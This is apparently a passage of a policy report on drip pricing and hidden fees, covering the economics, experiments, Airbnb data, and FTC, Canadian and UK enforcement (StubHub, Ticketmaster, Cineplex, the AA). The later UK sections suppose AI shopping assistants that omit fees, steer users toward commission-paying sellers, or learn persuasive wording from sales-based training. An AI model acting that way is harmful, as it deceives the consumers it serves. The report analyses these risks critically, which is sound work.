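Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide, breakfast costs almost nothing, and the hotel charges $30 for it. Naive guests don't think about breakfast until the morning, then buy it at the hotel. Aware guests go to a café instead, which costs them $10 in money and trouble. If two-thirds of guests are naive, breakfast earns the hotel an average of $20 per guest, and competition pushes the room price down to $80. The stay then costs a naive guest $110 and an aware guest $90, counting the café.

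If a rival offers a room and breakfast for $100 and advertises the trick, a naive guest who understands the advertisement becomes aware of it. The best deal for that guest is then to book the competitor's $80 room and eat breakfast at the café. The rival has paid to educate its competitor's customers without winning them over.

Let α be the share of naive guests, p the most they will pay for the extra, and e what it costs an aware guest to avoid it. A hotel can charge p and earn αp per guest, or charge e and sell to everyone. It earns more from the high, hidden price when α > e/p, which in the example means when more than a third of guests are naive.

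The argument holds only if aware guests can avoid the charge. Nobody can avoid a mandatory resort fee, so aware guests compare totals, and a hotel can win them with a lower total. Competition should therefore limit mandatory fees more than optional ones. But it doesn't help naive guests, who choose the hotel with the lowest first price, so a hotel that shows its full price loses them.

Fees revealed late can persist even when buyers are not naive. *Nested search* (2026) distinguishes models like Gabaix and Laibson's from others in which firms delay or complicate part of the price because this weakens competition by making prices harder to compare, even for buyers who expect a fee.

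One reply is that all sellers will eventually disclose their fees voluntarily if disclosure is free and buyers have accurate expectations. This argument comes from 1981 models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Buyers assume the worst about any price a seller hides, so sellers with low fees gain by revealing them. Buyers then conclude that the remaining silent sellers have high fees, which leads those sellers to disclose too. Many of StubHub's visitors evidently lacked accurate expectations.

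Experience seems to protect buyers only a little. In the StubHub data, the effect was only modestly smaller among frequent visitors, and Santana and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace in which people kept making poor decisions under drip pricing even with experience.

Reputation might discourage companies from revealing fees late, even if customers' learning does not. Participants who saw fees late in the first flight experiment were less satisfied than the others (5.39 out of 7, compared with 5.83) on questions that included whether they would fly with the airline again. Yet StubHub's customers came back just as often after paying fees that were revealed late, perhaps because they too believed that every company charges them.

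Itemised prices can help buyers, which is the best defence of dividing them. Travellers without bags pay less when bags are priced separately, and customers who see the delivery charge on a bill can tell how much they would save by collecting the order. But a seller can provide these benefits by itemising the price at the start.

### Airbnb after all-in prices

These experiments mostly hold sellers' prices fixed. A law that requires full prices also changes what sellers charge, and the most detailed evidence of this comes from Airbnb. In 2018 the European Commission demanded that Airbnb show guests the full price. From January 2019 people searching in the EU saw totals that included cleaning fees, while people elsewhere still saw the nightly price first. *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2024) tracks London listings through 2018 and 2019,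 with about a million monthly observations.

The change should have most affected hosts who depended more on EU guests. Tran and colleagues could not see where guests searched from, so they estimated each listing's exposure from the home locations of people who had reviewed places nearby. After the change, cleaning fees at the more exposed listings were about £0.60 to £0.70 lower than they would otherwise have been, or 2% of the average fee. A comparison with New York, where the old display remained, suggests a cut of about 4%.

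Some hosts raised their prices instead. Suppose one host charges £125 a night with no cleaning fee, and a neighbour charges £120 a night plus £30 for cleaning. Under the old display, the first host looks £5 more expensive. But a two-night stay with the neighbour works out at £135 a night, so once totals appear, the first host can see room to charge more. Among the quarter of listings that the new display made look most affordable, hosts raised prices by about £8 a night, or 6%, compared with other listings. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the work, reports that less professional hosts accounted for most of this increase.

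The hidden fees had apparently misled competing hosts as well as guests. Hosts without a cleaning fee had been undercharging relative to the market, and guests who used to find them lost a bargain when the fees were disclosed. That loss hardly justifies hiding the fees.

Bookings also rose at some listings and fell at others. At exposed listings outside the "more affordable" quarter, they rose by about 2.3 a month relative to listings in neither group, against an average of 11.8. These are presumably booked nights, since the average stay was 5.7 nights. At less exposed listings within that quarter, bookings fell by about 0.5 and stays became shorter. Comparing listings cannot show whether Airbnb's total sales fell, as StubHub's did when it showed full prices. Demand from EU visitors to London may also have changed in 2019 for reasons unrelated to fees, such as Brexit.

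A US rule requiring businesses to show total prices for short-term lodging and live-event tickets took effect on 12 May 2025, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets* (2026). Consumers' Checkbook checked the websites of the five largest US hotel companies and found that all of them showed totals. The rule does not cap fees, so compliance alone does not show that people pay less.

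### Itemising and delay compared

Few experiments compare partitioned and drip pricing directly, and their results conflict. In Huck and Wallace's experiment, people searched less, bought more and made worse choices when a mandatory charge was revealed late than when it appeared beside the base price. Santana and colleagues also describe work by Thomas Robbert and Stefan Roth in which late charges reduced people's stated intention to buy. Participants underestimated the total by less under drip pricing, but felt more deceived. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than purchases, which rose when fees were revealed late in the StubHub experiment.

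Abdullah Althenayyan and Vicki Morwitz presented the strongest recent evidence against itemising prices at an FTC conference in March 2026. Participants saw six hotels that differed in price and location, shortlisted three and chose one. In Hossain's summary, about 90% picked the best shortlist with all-inclusive prices, compared with about 70% under either partitioned or drip pricing. The final choice was best in about 50% of cases with all-inclusive prices, 25% with partitioned prices and 20% with drip prices. Most of the decline came from dividing the price, and revealing part of it late made little further difference.

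That is a reason not to assume itemised prices are safe. But participants earned nothing for choosing well, and Hossain asks whether they would have done better with real money at stake, or with surcharges in dollars instead of percentages. Working out six percentages is harder than adding $25 to $100. If arithmetic is the problem, a seller can solve it by printing the total above the breakdown.

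The case against late disclosure is stronger because delay gives buyers no benefit they would not get from seeing itemised charges at the start. Delay also changed what people bought, both on StubHub and in a supermarket. Sellers have a good excuse only when a charge depends on something they do not yet know, such as a delivery address, and even then they can give a range or a maximum.

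## Enforcement against hidden fees in the United States and Canada

The FTC could have treated hidden mandatory fees as deceptive at any time since 1983, when it set out its deception test. But under a general standard, each company can argue that its own page is clear enough. American regulators issued a rule on how hotels and ticket sellers must show the total price more than twelve years after warning hotels about such fees. Canada wrote its rule sooner, and one company has already contested it through a full hearing and an appeal.

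### Warnings to hotels

In May 2012 the FTC held a conference on drip pricing, and its chairman asked consumers to send in their experiences. Consumers commonly complained about resort fees, mandatory charges that some hotels add to the room rate. FTC staff then looked at hotel booking sites. The FTC told the hotels that some of these sites quoted a "total price" that covered only the room and taxes, although a resort fee could add as much as $30 a night. Several guests had learned of the fee only when they arrived.

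In November 2012, the FTC warned 22 hotel operators that quoting room prices with hidden fees might be illegal (FTC, 2012). In one of the letters, sent to a casino hotel in Reno, the agency treated the practice as a possible misrepresentation of the room price under section 5 of the FTC Act and wanted the total to be the most prominent figure on the page (*Warning Letter*, 2012).

A warning letter from the FTC carries no fine, and its recipient can ignore it until the agency sues. Five years after the FTC's warnings, *The Battle Over Mandatory Resort Fees* (Prywes and Kunin, 2017) reported that more hotels were charging resort fees and that many had raised them. Some of those hotels may have displayed the fee as the FTC wanted, but any that did so alone risked losing guests to competitors.

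### The airline rule and free speech

The Department of Transportation has its own power over unfair and deceptive practices by airlines. In April 2011 it issued a rule that required airlines to make the total price, including taxes, the most prominent figure in print advertisements and on websites, as the judges Tatel and Randolph (2012) explained when airlines challenged it. According to Schuman (2013), airlines could previously highlight the base fare as long as they disclosed the taxes at some point.

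Spirit Airlines, Southwest and Allegiant objected that the rule violated their freedom of speech. They argued that the base fare was true. They also wanted to print the taxes in large type so that passengers would notice how much of the fare went to the government, which they called political speech. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge in *Spirit Airlines v. Department of Transportation*. FindLaw reports that the court classed price advertising as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly. Kaplan Kirsch's *Court Rejects Challenge to Airline Passenger Bill of Rights* adds that the court did not think the rule prohibited airlines from saying anything, and found it reasonably related to preventing deception. Judge Randolph dissented in part. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spirit Airlines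 v. Department of Transportation* (2013).

The ruling let a regulator control the relative prominence of true statements without proving that each advertisement had misled someone. The precedent is narrow because the required figure was one undisputed number and the speaker was selling the product. Rules on what an AI assistant may say face stronger free-speech objections.

### What the FTC's fee rule requires

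The FTC began work on its own fee rule in 2022. It received more than 12,000 comments before it proposed a text in October 2023 and more than 60,000 afterwards, according to NYS Music's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Junk Fees, Requires All-In Pricing for Events, Travel*. The proposal covered any business that sold goods or services, but the final version, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. It took effect on 12 May 2025.

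Cooley's *FTC Finalizes Junk Fee Rule Aimed at Live-Event Ticket and Short-Term Lodging* (2024) summarises the rule's central requirement. A ticket seller or lodging business that shows a price must also display the total, with all mandatory fees included, in a clear and prominent way. The total may leave out government charges, shipping and optional extras, but the seller must disclose these before the buyer pays. Sellers also may not misrepresent what a fee is for. The table applies the rule to the concert ticket with a $100 base price and a $25 mandatory fee.

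| What the buyer sees first | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| "$100", with the fee added at checkout | Breach |
| "$100 + $25 fee", with no total | Breach |
| "$125", with the $100 and $25 in smaller print | Complies |
| "$125", with sales tax added before payment | Complies |

The second row shows that the rule also restricts partitioned pricing. Inside Class Actions' *Hidden No More* (2024) notes that the FTC uses this term for dividing a price without disclosing the total, which is narrower than the researchers' definition. Sellers may still itemise the price, so the rule preserves the main benefit of a breakdown.

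The last row shows a weakness in the FTC's rule, which lets sellers add taxes later, whereas the airline rule requires them in the headline price. If ticket buyers behave like the Californian supermarket shoppers, some will still underestimate what they will pay.

The rule covers every "offer, display, or advertisement" that gives a price, and it extends to online travel agencies and other intermediaries. A ticket site's AI assistant that answers "seats from $100" would therefore probably break it, whatever the site's web pages showed. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general-purpose assistant that repeats a price it found elsewhere and whose developer sells no tickets.

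The FTC estimated that the rule would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year of searching for total prices, worth more than $11 billion over a decade, or about $21 an hour. The estimate leaves out the money people lose when hidden fees lead them to choose the wrong ticket.

### Why the rule became narrower

The FTC says it chose to "first focus" on the two industries whose hidden fees it had begun examining more than a decade earlier. This explains why the agency kept tickets and hotels in the rule, but explains less well why it dropped every other industry a year after proposing to include them.

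Politics probably also contributed to the narrowing of the rule. According to *FTC Announces Rule on Junk Fees and Pricing Disclosures in Certain Industries* (2024), the narrower version passed four to one, with support from both parties. The vote came six weeks after a presidential election that was about to change the agency's leadership, and a rule covering the whole economy would have been an easier target for the incoming majority.

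Some states have gone further. California has required all-in prices for most consumer goods and services since July 2024, and Minnesota's similarly broad law took effect in January 2025. New York has required all-in prices for event tickets since 2022. In other states, the general ban on deception still applies to sellers outside the two industries, as it did to hotels in 2012.

For sellers covered by the rule, failing to show the total price is unlawful in itself, so the FTC no longer has to prove how a reasonable consumer would have understood the page. The rule also allows fines, which can exceed $53,000 per violation according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Today's the Day the FTC's Junk Fees Rule Goes into Effect* (2025). Under section 5 alone, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach.

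### StubHub and Ticketmaster

The FTC first used the rule against StubHub, alleging that the company showed prices without mandatory fees from 12 to 14 May 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). The agency sent StubHub a warning letter that month. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $10 million in customer refunds, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's chairman said that StubHub had chosen to "slow-walk compliance", as Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026) reports. StubHub had shown full prices across its site in 2014 and 2015, so it is very unlikely to have found the display technically difficult.

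Hypebot's *StubHub to refund $10M after FTC deceptive pricing charges* calls the payment a slap on the wrist for a company with annual revenue of $1.7 billion. That comparison is a little unfair, because StubHub would bring in only about $14 million over the three days at issue, based on its average daily revenue. If hiding the fees raised revenue by 21%, as in StubHub's own experiment, the company gained about $2.4 million from those days and paid back roughly four times as much. The estimate is rough because the days may not have been average and StubHub's main rivals were also hiding their fees during the experiment. $10 million is very little when set against the years in which StubHub added fees at checkout before the rule existed. According to Deceptive Design, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., had sued StubHub over its hidden fees in August 2024 and also criticised its countdown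 timers in that suit.

The case against Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, is much larger. The FTC and seven states filed it in September 2025, separately from the antitrust cases that could break up the company. The plaintiffs allege that Ticketmaster hid mandatory fees until the final step of checkout. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that these fees sometimes reached 44% of the total price. At that rate, a $125 ticket would first have appeared as $70.

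In the same lawsuit, the FTC also alleges that Ticketmaster let ticket brokers use software and thousands of fake accounts to get around its purchase limits, then earned a second fee when they resold the tickets. The company earned $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024. The internal communications that Houghton describes concern this claim about brokers, and allegedly show executives deciding against stronger measures to stop automated buying. Ticketmaster replies that it enforces its limits and is not liable for what brokers do.

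On 28 September 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a court asks whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it happened, so the ruling does not mean the FTC has proved any of its allegations. Live Nation must now hand over internal records, which could include any tests it ran of its price displays. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Live Nation raised twelve defences in October and that the FTC and the states asked the judge in November to strike out ten of them. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants October 2028.

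The new rule does not apply to anything Ticketmaster displayed before 12 May 2025, so the FTC has to meet the full deception test for those displays. Ticketmaster can argue, as StubHub could have done, that every buyer saw the total before paying.

### Cineplex and the first screen

Cineplex, Canada's largest cinema chain, has already tried a version of that argument and lost. In 2022, Parliament amended the Competition Act so that advertising a price that is "not attainable due to fixed obligatory charges or fees" counts as a false or misleading representation, unless the charges are ones a government imposes on buyers, such as sales tax. In June 2022, Cineplex began charging most online customers a fee of C$1.50 a ticket, on up to four tickets per purchase. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, took Cineplex to the Competition Tribunal in May 2023.

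Mactavish (2026), in *Cineplex Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition*, the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling, describes what customers saw:

1. After logging in, the customer reached a page that listed prices for adults, seniors and children, without the fee. A ribbon fixed to the bottom of the screen held a countdown timer, a subtotal of C$0.00 and a button marked "PROCEED".
2. When the customer added tickets, the subtotal changed to include the fee, with no explanation. For two tickets listed at C$14 each, it would have read C$31.
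3. The customer could press the button at once and move on to choosing seats. The explanation of the fee was at the bottom of the page, 1,330 pixels from the top, while more than 69% of internet users had screens no more than 1,080 pixels high.

Cineplex had a better defence than a seller that reveals its fee at checkout, because the correct total appeared seconds later on the same page as the ticket prices. Anyone who scrolled down could read why it was higher. The company compared these disclosures to small print at the bottom of a newspaper advertisement or on the back of a packet of crisps, which Canadian courts have treated as part of the whole representation.

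The Tribunal nevertheless judged the page by what customers saw on arrival, before scrolling or selecting a ticket. It reasoned that the ribbon formed a "false floor" that made the screen look complete, the timer suggested urgency, a typical purchase took about three minutes, and nothing gave customers a reason to scroll. The Court of Appeal upheld this approach and held that the decisions about print did not settle how to treat an interactive page.

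The Tribunal found that the subtotal did not correct the problem either, and that it added a second misleading element because the page now showed ticket prices and a sum that did not match. At the hearing, Cineplex's chief operating officer struggled to work out whether a sample subtotal included the fee. The company's expert accepted that people buying on a phone could complete the purchase without seeing the explanation or realising that they had paid more than the listed price.

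This fits the FTC's old contest case, in which nobody could enter without reading the correction. A correction counts only if people will take it in. An AI assistant that quotes a base price above a "book now" button, and explains the fee only if the user asks, also creates a false floor.

Cineplex also argued that the advertised price was attainable and the fee was not obligatory, because customers could avoid the fee by buying at the box office or joining its subscription club. The Tribunal replied that a price shown online has to be available online. It also considered the fee fixed, even though members of a loyalty scheme paid C$1 and club members paid nothing. Customers had to log in before seeing any prices, so Cineplex already knew which fee each would pay. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant that knows its user's account and quotes a price without the fee.

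### Proof and penalty

The Bureau did not have to find customers who had been deceived. Its evidence was mainly screen recordings of the buying process and testimony from two experts, a web designer and Vicki Morwitz, whose experiments began the research on partitioned pricing. Morwitz testified that the layout led people to underestimate the total. Cineplex pointed out that it had received no complaints, but the Tribunal gave this little weight. People who don't notice a fee are unlikely to complain about it.

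Intent played little part in liability. The Tribunal accepted that Cineplex had not designed the display to deceive, and counted this in the company's favour when setting the penalty. It also found that Cineplex had deliberately chosen a page that moved people quickly towards a purchase. A developer that trains an assistant to complete sales could similarly be liable without having intended to deceive anyone.

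The Tribunal ordered Cineplex to stop the practice for ten years and to pay C$38,978,000, all it had collected from the fee between June 2022 and December 2023. The law allowed a penalty of up to three times the benefit of the deception, or about C$117 million.

On appeal, Cineplex argued that it had benefited by less than the total it collected, because many customers would have paid the fee anyway. This makes economic sense. StubHub's experiment implies that about one in eight buyers would not have bought if they had seen the full price. If the same was true of Cineplex, only about C$5 million of the fees came from people who would not otherwise have paid them. The share could be quite different for a C$1.50 fee, especially as some people would have bought at the box office instead. But the court rejected the argument because Cineplex had not made it before the Tribunal and had offered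 no evidence of a lower figure. A company that has never tested its layout, or prefers not to produce the results, therefore risks a penalty based on all the fees it collected.

The Court of Appeal dismissed Cineplex's entire appeal on 21 January 2026. Cineplex asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in March, according to the court's docket, *Cineplex Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition* (2026). Nowak (2026), in *Cineplex Still Cashing In on Junk Fees Despite Record $38.9 Million Penalty*, reports that the company was still seeking permission in November and does not have to pay until its appeals end.

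### How well enforcement has worked

| Target | First official step | Position in late 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hotels | Warning letters, November 2012 | Fee rule in force since May 2025 | No fines from the letters |
| StubHub | Warning letter, May 2025 | Settled in April 2026 | $10 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue |
| Ticketmaster | Lawsuit, September 2025 | Awaiting trial, perhaps in 2028 | None so far |
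| Cineplex | Tribunal application, May 2023 | Penalty upheld, further appeal sought | C$39 million, or 2.8% of 2023 revenue, unpaid |

A specific rule seems to speed up enforcement. StubHub settled eleven months after its warning letter, while the FTC's case against Ticketmaster will take at least two and a half years to reach trial. The two cases differ in size and complexity, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. Even with a specific rule, a company can spend years disputing words such as "fixed", "obligatory" and "attainable", as the Cineplex case shows.

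Delay has also cost Cineplex little. The penalty covers fees only up to December 2023, although the Tribunal found that the company was still using the misleading display at the time of the 2024 hearing. Cineplex may lawfully keep charging the fee if it is properly disclosed, and the company earned C$22 million from it in 2025. Nowak reports that, because of the case, Cineplex agreed to show the fee more clearly. If it did so throughout 2025, many customers evidently pay the fee even when they can see it, which somewhat supports Cineplex's argument about the penalty.

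The penalty would go to the Canadian government, so customers who want their money back depend on class actions in British Columbia and Quebec. In April 2026 a British Columbia court allowed the drip-pricing claim there to continue (Carolino, 2026, *BC Supreme Court strikes double ticketing claim but not drip pricing claim*). Bennett Jones' *From First Price to Final Cost* (2026) finds that the major Canadian drip-pricing decisions of 2025 also mostly favoured claimants.

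Evidence on compliance is encouraging but thin. Consumers' Checkbook found totals on hotel websites, a clear change from what FTC staff saw in 2012, but it checked only big companies with a lot to lose, and only their own sites. A web page is also easier to check than an AI assistant, because an inspector sees more or less what customers see, while asking an assistant for a hotel price shows only how it answered that one question.

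## The United Kingdom's ban on drip pricing and its guidance on AI agents

Cineplex spent years disputing what its customers saw first and whether its fee was mandatory. Sellers have less to dispute under British law, because the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires a business that invites someone to buy to give the total price. Since 6 April 2025, leaving it out has been automatically unfair.

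The Act also gave new powers to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA can now investigate a company, order refunds and impose a fine without first going to court, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The maximum fine is 10% of the company's worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher.

### What the ban covers

The ban depends on two definitions, which appear in the CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) against the AA, a British motoring company that owns two driving schools. An invitation to purchase is any commercial information that indicates a product and its price and lets a consumer make a transactional decision, such as whether to buy the product. The information can be minimal, and the consumer need not be able to buy on the spot. The total price includes every fee, tax or other charge that the buyer has to pay.

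A ticket seller's assistant that answers "seats from £100" has probably made an invitation to purchase, so it should include any mandatory fee in that figure. The exceptions cover totals that the seller cannot reasonably calculate in advance, totals already apparent from the context, and media with too little space or time. The CMA interprets the last exception narrowly because "£125" takes up no more space than "£100". A lack of time might justify a voice assistant in leaving out some details, but it would hardly justify leaving out the total.

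The UK ban goes further than the FTC's fee rule because it applies to consumer products generally and does not let sellers add taxes later. In November 2026 the CMA reminded shops in an open letter, *Online retailers* (2026), that the total includes mandatory delivery fees. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* that the letter also addresses marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines. An AI assistant that compares prices from several shops does much the same job as these services, so its developer would be unwise to assume that the letter concerns only shops.

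### The AA's £3 booking fee

The AA sold driving lessons online under its own name and that of its other school, BSM. Each booking carried a mandatory £3 fee. A new customer who picked a two-hour package saw a price of £70, then £70 again on a summary page. The price became £73 only on the final payment page, after the customer had entered their personal details.

The CMA opened its investigation on 17 November 2025, and the AA changed its website the same day. The new version showed the fee beside each package's price but did not include it in that price. A ten-hour package appeared as £350 with a separate £3 fee, and the £353 total still appeared only at the end. The CMA found that this version also broke the law. The AA began showing the full total on every page to new customers in early December and to existing customers on 15 December.

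The ban therefore also covers partitioned pricing if the seller doesn't show the total. The hotel experiment by Althenayyan and Morwitz gives some support for this.

The CMA established that the fee was mandatory, that the AA could have calculated the total from the start and that the earlier pages omitted it. It did not have to find a learner who had misjudged the price. It did have to show harm to consumers' collective interests, which it inferred from the roughly 90,000 people who had bought lessons through these pages.

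An authority applying EU law would also have had to show that leaving out the fee was likely to change a transactional decision. A £3 fee is less than 1% of a £350 package, and a court might well doubt that it changed many decisions. The UK ban therefore catches some omissions that matter to almost nobody. This seems a minor drawback, since a trader can easily advertise the full price of £353.

On 15 April 2026 the CMA fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered it to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners. The refund covers the whole fee, so customers end up paying the price they first saw. It does not measure what they lost, since many would have paid £73 knowingly and existing customers had seen the fee mentioned from the start. But refunding the whole fee means the CMA does not have to estimate how each person would have behaved.

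### How a £3 fee led to a £4.2 million fine

The CMA calculated the fine in steps.

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% of the AA group's £1.45 billion turnover | £217.5 million |
| Co-operation | 5% off | £206.6 million |
| Proportionality | About 97% off | £7 million |
| Settlement | 40% off | £4.2 million |

The starting point was about £70 million above the legal maximum of £145 million, which is 10% of the group's turnover. The formula had little effect on the final fine, which the CMA set mainly by judging what was proportionate. It took into account that driving lessons were a small part of the business, that the breach had lasted less than a year and that the AA had collected only about £800,000 in fees. The CMA also expects fines to be lower early in the new regime, because it can penalise only conduct since April 2025.

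If all £800,000 counts as a gain from hiding the fee, the AA paid about six times as much in fines and refunds. A company expecting the same treatment would still expect to profit from hiding a fee if it thought its chance of being caught was below about one in six. The AA's real gain is uncertain because it might have collected many of the fees anyway, but the low first price might have brought in extra customers.

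The CMA rated the AA's culpability as high without finding that the AA had meant to break the law. The CMA considered it sufficient that its guidance, published two days before the ban took effect, described this kind of pricing as prohibited.

### Later cases

The AA case came out of a review of more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit*. The CMA then opened eight investigations, five of them about hidden fees. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that it had settled seven by mid-October 2026. The seven apparently include the AA's two driving schools as separate cases.

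| Company | Practice | Fine | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Booking fee missing from the first price | £4.2 million | Over £760,000 |
| Marks Electrical | Optional extras selected in advance | £720,000 | About £600,000 |
| StubHub UK | Delivery and service fees added at checkout | £889,200 | Over £590,000 |
| Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct | Various online pricing practices | Over £6 million in total | Over £440,000 in total |

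StubHub UK's case closely resembles the AA's. From 6 April to 7 December 2025, the company left mandatory fees out of the first price it showed, affecting more than 50,000 customers. Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026) reports that the CMA reduced a fine of about £1.5 million by 40% because the company admitted the breach, settled early and agreed not to appeal. The CMA (2026) announced the final figure on 23 June.

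Marks Electrical, which sells household appliances, selected paid extras for customers, who had to remove them if they didn't want them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pre-ticked and penalised* reports that nearly 40,000 customers are due a refund. Buyers would not necessarily incur these charges, so the ban on drip pricing did not cover them. Slaughter and May's *CMA settles with Marks Electrical over investigation into pre-selected extra charges* explains that the CMA relied instead on consumer-contract rules from 2013. Without those rules, it would have had to bring a harder case under a general test.

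The last of the original eight companies, the ticket reseller viagogo, has not sought a settlement. On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) announced its provisional finding that viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late on three websites. The company can now inspect the evidence and attend a hearing before three decision-makers, at least two of whom took no part in the investigation. If it loses, it can appeal in court. The CMA stresses that nobody should assume viagogo has broken the law.

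The CMA has since opened more investigations, including one into Red Driving School over pricing and others into a health club and two travel companies, according to EconoTimes' *UK Watchdog Opens Pricing Investigations Into Gym and Travel Firms* (2026). The CMA has made no findings against any of them.

Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act (DMCCA)* reports that the CMA also uses AI agents to look for breaches, monitoring the steps customers take on websites on a scale that human inspectors could hardly match. The drip-pricing ban suits this approach because software can record the first price, continue to the payment page and flag any increase. A person may still have to check whether the buyer could have avoided the added charge. If most companies now expect to escape notice, cheap inspections like these could deter them more than larger fines would.

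### A fixed ban and a general standard

The AA case took five months from the opening of the investigation to the fine, less than half the time the FTC needed to settle with StubHub in the United States.

The ban only partly explains this speed. A company that admits a breach can get up to 40% off its fine, and settling also avoids a long dispute. After a year on the viagogo case, the CMA has reached only provisional findings. The companies that settled also gave up their right to appeal, so the courts won't test the wording of the ban in those cases. Viagogo could still dispute which charges a buyer will "necessarily incur".

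The ban more clearly changes what the CMA has to prove. Under a general standard such as the FTC's deception test, an enforcer has to show how reasonable people would probably understand a page. With the ban, the CMA compares the first price with the final one and checks that the difference was unavoidable. Businesses can make the same comparison before they publish a page.

The drawback of this simplicity is that lawmakers can ban outright only what they can describe in advance. They could describe leaving out the total price because everyone agrees on how to add up a bill. No comparable formula exists for how much an assistant should stress the view from a seat or the disappointment of people who sat further back.

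Suppose a ticket seller's assistant writes, "The front seats are £125 including fees. Some people at the back said they couldn't see." The price is complete, so the message doesn't breach the ban. But if only two of 500 reviewers at the back complained, the second sentence may mislead. The CMA could still bring a case under the general tests for misleading practices, which the Act keeps alongside the ban. It would have to show that the sentence was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, and the case would be slower and less certain than one under the ban.

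A fixed ban may also leave more gaps when the seller uses an assistant optimised on user choices. A human designer who can no longer hide a fee has to think of another trick, whereas training that rewards an assistant for sales will favour whatever other wording sells best, even if the developer forbids it to leave out the fee. The ban is still worth having because it removes a common and well-measured harm with little downside. But the more a developer relies on sales to train its assistant, the more the general standard is needed to address manipulative wording that the ban doesn't cover.

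### The guidance on AI agents

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) sets out how it would apply existing law to businesses whose AI agents answer queries, process refunds, recommend products or run marketing campaigns. Its main principle is that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A hotel whose booking assistant misleads guests therefore cannot simply blame the developer.

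Under the guidance, a business should train its AI agent to respect customers' rights and to avoid misleading them by what it says or leaves out. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. It should also test the agent before release, have someone with suitable experience review its exchanges regularly, and correct faults quickly, especially when the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

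RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The guidance could still lead to larger fines, however. The CMA rated the AA's culpability as high because published guidance had already described its practice as unlawful, and it could apply the same reasoning in a case about an AI agent. That reasoning should hold for a clear instruction, such as the requirement that prices in AI-generated marketing include all unavoidable charges, but would be less persuasive for a general instruction not to mislead.

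The CMA suggests A/B tests as one way to evaluate an agent and improve its performance, but does not say what the business should measure. A business that measures revenue, as StubHub did in 2015, could follow this advice and still choose the more misleading of two agents. It would learn more by asking users, after each conversation, what they expected to pay and which alternatives they thought they had.

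Human review has a similar weakness. A reviewer who reads one conversation can notice a wrong price or a refusal to honour a refund, but would have to compare many conversations to notice that the assistant tends to describe the most profitable hotel a little more warmly.

### Steering

The guidance comes closest to addressing steering in its example of a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the results to match those preferences, and the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and what links the business has with suppliers. If a customer asks for the cheapest hotel and the agent lists a more expensive one first because that hotel pays commission, the business has failed to meet the customer's request, regardless of what it discloses.

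The CMA published a research paper on the same day, as Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) explains. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* highlights the concern that businesses might design agents to steer consumers towards results that serve the business, or have commercial incentives to do so. Ashurst, another law firm, describes the paper's example of an agent that monitors prices, negotiates, switches providers and buys things for its user. The CMA lists hidden incentives among the risks, and its safeguards include clear disclosure and mandatory confirmation. Confirmation prevents some errors but does little against steering, because a user who approves a £125 hotel room may not know that the agent passed over an equally good one for £110.

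The guidance works best when the customer has asked for something precise. A request for "a nice hotel near the sea" may match fifty hotels, and a commission or a sales-based reward can then determine which one the agent recommends without going against any stated preference. The CMA does not say how strongly an agent may favour a supplier once the business has disclosed the link, and it does not discuss agents that have learned persuasive wording from past sales. Such an agent may have no supplier link to disclose, and telling a customer that it was "trained on purchases" would explain very little about why a particular sentence appeared.

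The law is also less clear about an agent that shops for its user and belongs to neither the shop nor a comparison service. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, written when no regulator had issued guidance on such agents, calls the position "uncertain and untested". The CMA has since removed some of the doubt. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law applies to it and that suppliers must give users the right information at the right time. Meta had already changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA, and those talks continue.

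The CMA also expects a company to present a personal agent in a way that matches how the agent operates. This could become a workable test for steering. If a company promotes an agent as working for the user but trains it to favour shops that pay the company, the promotion is misleading even if every recommendation is accurate. An enforcer could compare the company's advertising with its training objectives and wouldn't need to define a neutral recommendation. But the test depends on what the company promised, so it would be much weaker against a company that promises only "helpful suggestions".

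## The Amazon Prime case: misleading design without a hidden price

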